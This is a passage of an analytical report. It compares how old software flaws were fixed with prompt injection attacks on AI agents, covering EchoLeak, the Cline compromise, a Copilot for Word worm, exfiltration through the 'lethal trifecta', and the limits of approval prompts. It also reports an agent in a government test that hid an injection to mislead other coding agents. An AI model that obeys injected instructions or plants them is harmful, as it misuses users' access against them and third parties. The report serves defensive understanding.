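| Office macros | The fix was to allow only signed macros, which administrators could do in Office 2010 | 12 |
| SQL injection | The fix was MySQL's support for parameterised queries, from June 2004 | Under 1 |
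| Cross-site scripting | The fix was automatic escaping, which Django turned on when it introduced it | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting | The default has to cover the whole web | 26 so far |

The MySQL date comes from CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). Counting from that date leaves almost no delay, because Ruby on Rails appeared the same year. The 12-year figure also overstates how long programmers neglected a known problem, because nobody had published the attack before December 1998. A programmer who ignored placeholders in 1995 gave up some speed but did not leave a known vulnerability open. The delay from publication was about six years. Measured the same way, macros took almost 28 years, which makes them the slowest of the four cases instead of the second fastest.

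The evidence is fairly robust that Microsoft took about a year to make its block on attached programs the default and at least six years to do the same for macros from the internet, and that the fixes for SQL injection and cross-site scripting are still not universal.

The dates when harm fell are the least reliable, because most of the counts come from companies that sell security products. Even the commonly cited toll of the MOVEit breach, reported in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024), comes from a security vendor.

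Any explanation of these intervals is tentative, because there are at least five plausible causes and only four cases, two of which involve the same company. A list of famous cases also probably makes fixes look more likely than they are, because people remember flaws that did great damage and were then fixed.

### Why insecure software sold

Economic incentives can explain most of the delay. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. He expected trouble wherever the people able to protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

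His main example was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

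Microsoft was in a similar position to the European banks, since it did not pay for the 2,800 hours of work that the US Department of Labor lost to ILOVEYOU. The victims were also not always the people who had been careless. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop their computer from attacking someone else's. A mass-mailing worm creates the same problem, since much of the harm falls on people in the infected user's address book.

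Buyers could not punish careless vendors because they could not recognise them. Anderson explains the problem using the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad ones are on offer, and once buyers realise this the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot tell which products are secure, so a vendor who spends more on security cannot easily charge more.

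Independent testing could in principle solve this, but under the main international scheme the vendor paid for the test. Anderson thought this encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient tester, and the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

Vendors also had reason to release products quickly. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching to another is expensive, so the first successful product often keeps its market. Anderson considered it "perfectly rational" in such a market to release a product early and fix it later. A vendor also needs other companies to write software for its product, and strict security makes their work harder. Microsoft's fear that competitors would benefit if it turned macros off fits this account.

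The account explains less well why Microsoft blocked attached programs so quickly in 2000. The main change was in the publicity. Microsoft still bore few of the direct costs, and the block and the accompanying guard on the address book broke other companies' products.

### Disasters and the Trustworthy Computing memo

ILOVEYOU is the clearest example of a disaster leading to a structural fix. Microsoft had resisted one for years, then announced the Outlook update eleven days after the outbreak. But two more worms, Code Red and Nimda, infected Microsoft's web server software in 2001. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names all three as the attacks that led Bill Gates to change the company's priorities.

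Gates, Microsoft's chairman, announced the change in a memo to all full-time staff on January 15, 2002. The Register published the full text in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that Microsoft had made its software more compelling by adding features, but that when it had to choose between features and security, "we need to choose security." He said products should emphasise security "right out of the box" and gave the change to Outlook as an example. The Register commented that this simple change had taken "years of grinding public humiliation".

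The memo also had a commercial purpose. Gates was promoting .NET, Microsoft's new platform for online services, and warned that companies were slow to move their business online because they did not trust the available software.

To act on the promise, Microsoft had 7,000 programmers stop development for February 2002 and take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites The New York Times. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, reported that users generally welcomed the memo more warmly than industry observers did. One sceptic, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that Microsoft had been patching individual programs without reconsidering the architecture that left them open to attack. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that progress on trustworthiness is harder to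 judge than progress on performance or features.

A year later, Gates emailed a progress report to millions of customers, partners and employees, as CRN's *Gates Memo* reported. The Slammer worm struck that month, and Blaster followed in August 2003. Both exploited programming errors in Microsoft's products.

Gates's memo mostly fails to explain the four fixes because the timing doesn't fit. Microsoft had released the Outlook block 19 months before the memo and had already made it the default in Outlook 2002. Macros from the internet kept running for another 20 years after the memo, although they were a clear example of the choice between features and security that Gates described. The memo may have helped indirectly, since Windows XP Service Pack 2, which came out of this period, introduced the label on downloaded files that the macro block later relied on.

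Disasters explain the fixes for the two web flaws even less well. Ruby on Rails made it easy to write queries safe from SQL injection in 2004, before the CardSystems breach became public. Django added automatic escaping against cross-site scripting about three years after the Samy worm, which does not suggest an urgent response. Microsoft suspended its own outgoing email because of Melissa, but it did not block macros in response. A disaster seems to have produced a quick fix only when one company could make the change in a few weeks and most users would hardly miss what they lost.

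### Making someone pay

Anderson's argument suggests a different remedy, making those who can fix the flaw bear its cost. From 2003, American states, regulators and card companies began doing this to organisations that held personal data.

California's breach-notification law, which took effect in July 2003, required companies to tell residents when an intruder had obtained certain unencrypted personal data. By 2018 every state had a similar law. These laws addressed part of the used-car problem by letting customers learn that a company had failed to protect them. In December 2004 the card companies agreed on a common security standard for businesses that handle card data. Businesses that violated it risked penalties or losing the ability to accept cards. The Federal Trade Commission treated it as deception when a company promised to keep data safe but left a well-known flaw open.

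This pressure should have worked best against SQL injection, because an attack can expose a whole database at once and the organisation that loses the data has often written the faulty code or paid for it. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with the rise of frameworks, which began in the same two years. The available figures can't reliably separate the two effects.

Official penalties were also small compared with the other costs of a breach. TalkTalk's fine was less than 1% of what the company estimated the attack had cost it. The maximum fine in Britain was £500,000 until 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, raised it to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

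Rules can also encourage the wrong fix. The card standard accepted a web application firewall in place of a code review, so a company could comply with this partial fix and leave the flaw in its code.

Legal pressure was weaker for cross-site scripting. An attack usually takes data from visitors one at a time, so it seldom causes the single large loss that leads to a notification or a fine. This may partly explain why the flaw has lasted longer. Attachments and macros faced hardly any legal pressure. Microsoft changed both defaults without a law that made it pay for the damage, so liability was not necessary. Liability might have greatly shortened the 17 years between Melissa and the option to block outside macros, but nobody tried it.

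### One company or thousands of developers

After the Gates memo, Bruce Schneier pointed out in Schneier on Security that Microsoft's monopoly meant its decisions could significantly affect the security of the whole internet. The two Microsoft cases, email attachments and Office macros, support this. Microsoft had the Outlook update ready in about five weeks. In 2022 it changed the macro default for most subscribers through an ordinary software update, this time without requiring users to buy a new version.

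But Microsoft had the same power over macros in 1995. That control let it act quickly once it had decided to, but gave it little reason to act. It may even have made the decision harder, because when one company sets the default for everyone, customers who rely on the dangerous feature all complain to that company. Microsoft briefly withdrew its macro block in July 2022 after such complaints.

On the web, nobody could make such a decision for everyone. The makers of frameworks came closest. A change to Django's templates protected every new site that used them, but not old sites or those built with other tools. PHP's developers had more influence, but they first used it for magic quotes, a partial fix they later had to remove. Google could make safe templates compulsory only for its own developers. Central control therefore seems close to necessary for a fast and complete fix, but the macro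 case shows it is far from sufficient.

### Making the safe way the easy way

Parameterised queries took little extra work, but developers kept pasting text into commands. The queries spread widely once object-relational mappers made them the easier option.

The best evidence on how difficulty affects adoption comes from cross-site scripting, because the same community of developers was offered both easy and difficult defences. Automatic escaping requires almost no work from programmers, and the makers of most popular frameworks adopted it. Content Security Policy and Trusted Types can both require developers to rework a site's existing scripts, and few sites use either at full strength. The comparison is imperfect because these defences do different jobs, but it involves fewer other differences than any comparison between the four cases.

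Most people did not have to do anything to handle attachments and macros the safe way. Only the minority who emailed programs or shared macros through the cloud had to do extra work.

### How much people still needed the feature

A fix might also become possible because people stop needing what it takes away, though the evidence for this is mixed. Email attachments fit reasonably well, since by 2000 people could download programs from websites instead. Cross-site scripting is a counterexample, because sites depended on scripts far more in 2010 than in 2000. A ban became less realistic every year, so defenders had to find ways to block strangers' scripts while letting the site's own scripts run. The explanation doesn't apply to SQL injection, because visitors had never needed to send commands to a database.

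Macros are the most disputed case. In *Macro viruses*, Peter Seebach (2002) argued that a safer default would have inconvenienced few people, because most users never deliberately used macros and would not miss them. He compared macros with a feature of vi, a Unix text editor. Early versions of vi could carry out commands from the first lines of a file, and attackers used this on a few machines. Keith Bostic left the feature out of nvi, his replacement for vi, and according to nvi's documentation it would "never be implemented". Bostic thought Microsoft was removing its macro feature so gradually that users would lose most of it anyway.

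The comparison is limited because few businesses depended on commands hidden in text files, while many had built everyday work around Office macros. In 2022 enough businesses still relied on macros that Microsoft hesitated to block them. By then the need for macros had changed less than the precision of the block. Companies could keep the macros they had written themselves and lose only those from the internet, which few people wanted.

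All four fixes relied on a boundary that stopped the attack and that ordinary users rarely needed to cross. Outlook blocked programs but still delivered documents. A parameterised query accepts any value without running it as a command, and escaping displays a comment in full without running it as code. If lasting fixes share a common condition, this may be the best candidate, although it is easier to recognise such a boundary afterwards than to know in advance that one exists.

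### From advice to legal duties

In 2024, the US government was still urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection and cross-site scripting. CISA and the FBI published an alert on SQL injection on March 25, after the MOVEit breach (CISA, 2024). A second alert, on cross-site scripting, followed on September 17 (CISA, 2024).

In their SQL injection alert, CISA and FBI asked senior executives to order a formal review of their companies' code, and customers to ask whether their vendors had done one. They rejected cleaning up user input as a main defence, calling it "brittle" and hard to enforce at scale. They wanted companies to enforce parameterised queries through their development tools, so that programmers would get the safe form by default. For cross-site scripting, they recommended frameworks that handle escaping, along with automated checks against unsafe functions, in *Malicious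 Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems* (2024).

Both alerts told companies to eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of correcting them one at a time. A calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper supports this. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find thousands, but probably not the attacker's. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug after a year at 10%, though his figures imply about 1%. The defender does much better with a single change that removes a large share of the bugs.

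The alerts said that customers, the economy and national security were "bearing the brunt" of vendors' decisions, which is close to Anderson's diagnosis, but they imposed no duties on vendors and did not change their incentives. The September alert invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge. An editor at the security training organisation SANS doubted that advice would be enough and wrote in SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design". In Edgescan's tests the following year, SQL injection was still the most common severe flaw in public web applications.

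The European Union has gone further, through two laws that are only now taking effect. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

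Most of the Act applies only from December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). Manufacturers will then have to ship products with secure default settings, which Microsoft long declined to do with macros. The Act would cover a product like MOVEit, but generally not a company's own website, so flaws like the one at TalkTalk would remain a matter for data protection law.

The second law is the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It extends this liability to software and AI, as Inside Privacy explains, and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove one.

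In most countries, manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A vendor could hardly use this defence for SQL injection, which security experts have called "unforgivable" since 2007.

National governments have been slow to put the directive into law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, effective December 9. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that the law covers damage to privately used data and exempts open-source software developed outside a business. German courts must still decide when a software error entitles someone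 to compensation.

The directive lets individuals, but not businesses, claim compensation, so it would not have covered most of the losses from ILOVEYOU or the Heartland breach. It is also too new to have changed anything. If it works, the effect should appear first in consumer software, where victims have rarely been able to make a vendor pay.

### Usefulness or neglect

Who would have lost something from an earlier fix differs from case to case, though people often defend these long delays as necessary to keep software useful.

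SQL injection persisted through neglect. The SANS editor calls it the "least necessary" vulnerability, and visitors to a website would have lost nothing if every query had used parameters. Rewriting old code was expensive for its owners, but no useful feature depended on keeping the flaw. Programmers had a good excuse for writing vulnerable queries before 1998, and those using PHP with MySQL had a partial one until 2004.

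Making email attachments safer meant giving up a little usefulness, and Microsoft seems to have overestimated how much. Most complaints about the 2000 update were about the guard on the address book, and the block on attached programs is still in place after 26 years.

In 1999 Microsoft could not have turned off all macros without disrupting many of its business customers. In 2004 Windows began labelling files from the internet. The label was unreliable in places, but it gave Office a way to distinguish an outsider's macro from a company's own. Microsoft took 12 years to offer a block based on the label and another six to turn it on for everyone. Some of that delay protected customers' work, but more of it looks like commercial caution that left users who never needed macros exposed. That caution was rational for Microsoft in Anderson's sense, but it is hard to justify by the usefulness of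 macros.

Cross-site scripting has elements of both. The modern web depends on scripts, and a site that wants to restrict them strictly may have to rebuild working pages. That work explains much of the slow progress with Content Security Policy and Trusted Types. It does not explain why a programmer would display a visitor's comment without escaping it. This was a known mistake in 2000, and popular frameworks have prevented it automatically since 2008.

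## How prompt injection reaches AI agents, and why connected agents are used anyway

An AI agent that handles email has to read messages from anyone who knows the address, including strangers. A stranger can attack it using only ordinary sentences, and in some cases the agent's owner doesn't have to open or click on anything.

### One attack from start to finish

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's own web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The browser has a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type as the user would, including on sites where the user is logged in.

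The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Nothing happens until the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on that, the agent comes across the email and treats its instructions as genuine. It sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

The chief executive would have no technical reason to doubt the letter, since it came from the user's real account. Other indirect attacks follow the same course. A stranger's text ends up where the agent will look, and the agent reads it during a legitimate task and acts on it with its own access, which makes the agent another confused deputy.

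OpenAI found this attack itself, using a language model it had trained to break into the agent by trial and error. It then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and gave all Atlas users the improved version.

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that such attacks don't work every time. An agent that has ignored one malicious email may still follow the instructions in an identical copy.

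### The lethal trifecta

People buy AI agents partly because they can access private data, read content from untrusted sources, and send information out. Together, these three abilities let an attacker steal data through an agent. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

| Ability | What the user gains | What an attacker gains |
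|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Answers based on the user's own email, files and calendar | Something worth stealing |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Summaries of incoming mail and research on the web | A way to give the agent instructions |
| A way to send information out | Replies, bookings and shared documents | A way to receive what the agent finds |

An inbox provides the first two, because it holds private correspondence and anyone can write to it. The third is harder to avoid than it looks, because an agent that can display an image from the web can also leak data. The image's address can contain the stolen text, which the website's owner will receive.

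*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) records a flaw of this kind in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious message could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. The product's Content Security Policy limited where images could come from, but it allowed a Google address that also hosted forms. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

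Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, but it also removes part of what the user paid for. Willison thinks the third is the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing connections. The company's head of security said it was "not meant for everyone" because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. Willison inferred from the new mode that the default settings do not reliably stop a determined thief.

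The trifecta tests only for data theft. The resignation letter did harm without revealing any secrets. An agent that can delete files or make payments is dangerous if it reads untrusted content, even with no private data to leak.

Users can also assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. One tool may read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither maker can see the combination. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, released a connector that had all three abilities by itself. It could read public bug reports written by anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes.

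### From a name to EchoLeak

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Many developers took the name to mean jailbreaking, in which users get a chatbot to say something its maker has forbidden. In an indirect injection, however, the user is the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem.

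Early in 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was already in public use. Between April 2023 and February 2025, according to Willison's list, researchers found ways to steal data from 14 products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and xAI's Grok. The makers fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. But the models still followed strangers' instructions, so researchers could keep looking for other routes.

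In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) calls it the first known attack on an AI agent that required no click. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the background, searched internal files for sensitive data, and concealed where the instructions had come from.

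Careful users had some protection against ILOVEYOU, which ran only if they double-clicked the attachment, and against most later macro malware, which ran only if they clicked "Enable Content". Being careful would not have protected them against EchoLeak, which required no click.

Aim found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and took about five months in all. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered this very slow and said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration.

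After Atlas launched in October 2025, researchers also showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what its agent did, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

### The Cline compromise

The best-documented attack on real users began with a bug report for Cline, an open-source tool that helps programmers write code with AI. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort the bug reports that people file on its GitHub page. Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that the agent had broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report.

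The agent read the title of each report as part of its prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in a title. The agent could also run commands. It lacked the credentials needed to publish new versions of Cline, but Willison explains that it shared temporary storage with the process that had them, and an attacker could use that storage to get from the agent to that process.

Adnan Khan privately warned Cline of a flaw and published it on February 9, 2026, after Cline did not respond promptly. On February 17 an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to the flaw Khan had described. Khan writes that the flaw existed until February 9, but the stolen credential worked until Cline revoked it on February 17.

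GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) says that the altered version differed from the real one only in also installing OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that many people were installing on purpose at the time. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The number of people affected may be lower than the headline suggests, because one person can download a program several times and automated systems download programs too. The AI Incident Database records that Cline found no evidence that the attack had exposed user data.

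The damage was small because the attacker did little. With the same credential, they could have sent programmers a version that stole passwords. The victims had not chosen to take this risk, and most of them probably did not know that an agent was reading Cline's bug reports.

### The Copilot for Word worm

An injection can also make an agent spread it to other agents. *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024) describes a laboratory example in which an email assistant copied malicious instructions into its replies, where the recipient's assistant would read them.

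On July 28, 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a version of the attack that worked in Microsoft Word. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that someone has hacked. The employee asks Copilot to use the analysis as a source for a financial report. Hidden text in the analysis makes Copilot change figures in the report and copy the hidden text into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source, Copilot does the same to the colleague's document, even if the original analysis is gone.

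The instructions were in small white letters on a white background. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that Word removes the colour and size of text before passing it to the model, so Copilot receives text that the reader cannot see. In Måløy's test, the worm halved the figures. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the user did not have to attach the infected file, because Copilot could find it while searching the user's online storage for relevant material.

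Måløy had reported the worm to Microsoft on March 6. Microsoft released a first mitigation on April 3, in a new editing feature. By April 9 Måløy had confirmed that the mitigation blocked the original wording and found another that worked. On July 14 Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. When the findings came out, after 144 days, the attack still worked. Måløy withheld the exact wording but argued that companies could not protect themselves from a problem they had never heard of.

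The worm spreads much as the Concept macro virus did in 1995, through documents that people share for work. Unlike Melissa, it cannot mail itself to contacts in an address book, and each new infection requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot. It should therefore spread more slowly, but changed figures may be harder to notice than a flood of email. Måløy reported a demonstration, with no known victims.

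Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, read them before giving them to Copilot, and check what Copilot produces. The Next Web says that this is close to doing the work yourself.

Microsoft had more success with two other Copilot flaws that Måløy reported in 2026. One let a web page plant a false memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer. The other let emails from outsiders manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for example to make it insert internal material into a reply to the attacker. Microsoft's fix for this second flaw works only if a setting that marks external senders is on, so not every organisation is protected by default.

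### How much harm is on record

Researchers are finding flaws much faster than victims are reporting losses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

There is also evidence that people outside research are attempting prompt injection. Microsoft has observed numerous attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants through links that fill in a prompt when clicked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. These are signs of intent, but they don't show how often an attack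 succeeded or how much harm it did.

In July 2026, an AI agent attempted a prompt injection while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with live internet access. The agent mistook a real software project for part of the exercise. Willison writes that it tried to get malicious code accepted and hid an injection in a bug report to mislead other coding agents. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

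Some incidents only look like prompt injection. In a case Willison noted in June 2026, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. They asked openly and used no hidden instructions. Meta had given the assistant the power to change who controlled an account, and it did so for people who had no right to the accounts.

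Two incidents from the autumn also had other causes. In September, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, describes the agent as the attacker's tool, not its victim. In November, a coding agent accidentally leaked passwords after failing to find a configuration file, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells protection against such incidents.

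The known losses from prompt injection are therefore small, but the record is probably incomplete. Everyone who depends on a mail server notices when it is overloaded, but if an agent sends a file to a stranger, the victim may never find out. An EchoLeak attack would also have hidden its own source. If an injected instruction puts a wrong figure in a report, the error may pass for an ordinary mistake.

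### Vendors' warnings

In 1995 Microsoft played down the first widespread macro virus as a "prank". AI companies have been much more open about prompt injection. Two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It acknowledged that Atlas's agent gives attackers more opportunities, but expected to reduce the risk over time.

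Google was similarly direct about Antigravity, a coding tool with a built-in agent that it released in November 2025. Willison reports that Google listed data theft and running malicious code through prompt injection as "known issues" that it was working to fix, but would not pay outsiders for reporting. In March 2026, Anthropic released an automatic mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second model decides whether each action is safe. Anthropic warned in the documentation that this model might still allow some risky actions. In August it made the mode the default on most plans, citing favourable test results.

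A warning is useful only if users can act on it. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, give it narrow tasks, and check its confirmation requests carefully. Following any of this advice makes the agent less convenient. Someone who wants an agent to manage their inbox cannot keep it logged out of their email, and the more confirmation requests it makes, the less work it saves. OpenAI says that narrow instructions make attacks harder but do not remove the risk.

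### How widely people use connected agents

The popularity of OpenClaw suggests how little such warnings have discouraged people. OpenClaw is a free personal assistant, written by the programmer Peter Steinberger, that connects to people's messaging apps. Willison found that it had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub when it was two months old, even though it took some effort to set up. A star is a bookmark and doesn't prove that anyone installed the program, but few projects attract so many so quickly.

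Businesses have bought connected assistants too. The Next Web reports that Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July 2026, and that the company said weekly use rivalled that of Outlook and Teams. Copilot can read a company's email and documents, so for many of these seats it probably has access to both private data and untrusted content. It is unclear from the sales figures how many buyers had considered prompt injection, or how much each had allowed Copilot to do.

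In June 2025, by contrast, Gruss told Goldman that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into everyday use. He thought this was why most organisations had not yet widely adopted them. His company sold protection to those customers, so it benefited from their fear and may have met the most worried ones. But his account and Microsoft's sales figures can both be true, because a company may hesitate to build its own agent and still turn on an assistant that comes with software it already uses.

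### Normalization of deviance

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found many prompt injection flaws, argues that companies are getting used to a danger they have not removed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but NASA came to treat it as acceptable because those flights returned safely. In cold weather in January 1986, a seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

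Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger, who applies the idea to agents. Companies let a model's unreliable output trigger important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they reduce human oversight and come to mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

The argument may be stronger for agents than it was for the shuttle because attackers, unlike cold weather, can wait until agents control enough money or data to be worth the effort. A year with few attacks while agents have little access is therefore poor evidence of how many to expect once they have much more.

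It has the weakness that a company that relaxes its rules because its defences have improved can look much the same from outside as one that has merely been lucky. There is some evidence that defences have improved. In a public challenge in 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from one OpenClaw assistant by email, and all failed. Willison saw this as a sign that the training of newer models was working, but not as a guarantee against a more skilled attacker.

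Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, though he wrote in August that he very much hoped to be wrong. The Cline compromise came closest to this among the attacks described here. It reached thousands of computers through a trusted program, and a more destructive attacker could have used it to cause the kind of disaster he predicted.

### The case for deploying now

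One argument for using agents despite the risk is that they can do useful work. In December 2025 Willison, who remained deeply sceptical of browser agents, tried one when he couldn't remember where he had set an option for his website and found the control panel difficult to navigate. The agent found the setting in under two minutes. He watched it "like a hawk", but called the experience very positive.

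Someone who expects many such gains and sees few recorded losses can reasonably decide that the benefits outweigh the risks. If OpenAI is right that a complete solution is unlikely, waiting for one may mean waiting indefinitely. People kept using email after ILOVEYOU for similar reasons, and most would say that was the right decision.

This reasoning is most persuasive when mistakes do little harm and the user can undo them. Willison still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The reasoning is also most persuasive when the person who takes the risk would suffer the loss, which often isn't the case with agents. An inbox contains other people's secrets as well as its owner's. A client who emails medical or financial details to an adviser gains little from the adviser's assistant, and may not know it exists.

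## Agent defences set beside the fixes that worked before

Most defences against prompt injection resemble something that people tried on one of the four older flaws.

| Agent defence | Older counterpart | Structural? | What it costs the user | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user to approve actions | Macro warnings | No | Time and attention | In Claude Code, until August 2026 |
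| A second model that approves actions | Macro warnings, without the user | No | A few wrongly blocked actions | In Claude Code, on most plans since August 2026 |
| Filters and training | Filtering of input | No | Little | Usually |
| Fixing the plan first (CaMeL) | Parameterised queries | Yes, for the choice of actions | Some tasks fail, and the rest cost more | No |
| Rules for each task (Progent) | Outlook's list of blocked file types | Yes, for actions outside the rules | Some tasks fail, and the rest run slower | No |
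| Closing the exits (Lockdown Mode) | Attachment blocking and Content Security Policy | Yes, for the exits it closes | Live browsing and agent mode, among others | No |
| Sandboxes | Protected View in Office | Yes, for whatever is outside the sandbox | Setup work and lost connections | Not in Claude Code |

Users mostly get the partial fixes automatically, but they or their developers have to choose the structural ones.

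### Asking the user to approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it normally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Like Word's macro warning, the request interrupted people's work and left the decision to them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to find out how well permission prompts work, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers knew about the evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%).

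Having people review the commands as well would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. About one dangerous command in ten would have got past both. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits if its agents can work longer without interruption. But its data from real use suggest a similar problem. Users approve 97% of prompts, although most of those commands are probably safe. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Word users had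 done much the same when they turned off the macro warning permanently.

People do better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of an online game about approving agents' commands missed one threat in three over 40,000 plays. It concedes that some commands were ambiguous because the risk depended on how the user had set up their computer, which is often true of real prompts too.

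Users also seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Rejecting a plan may just mean the user wants a different approach, but the gap suggests that asking users a few important questions works better than asking many small ones.

### A second model in place of the user

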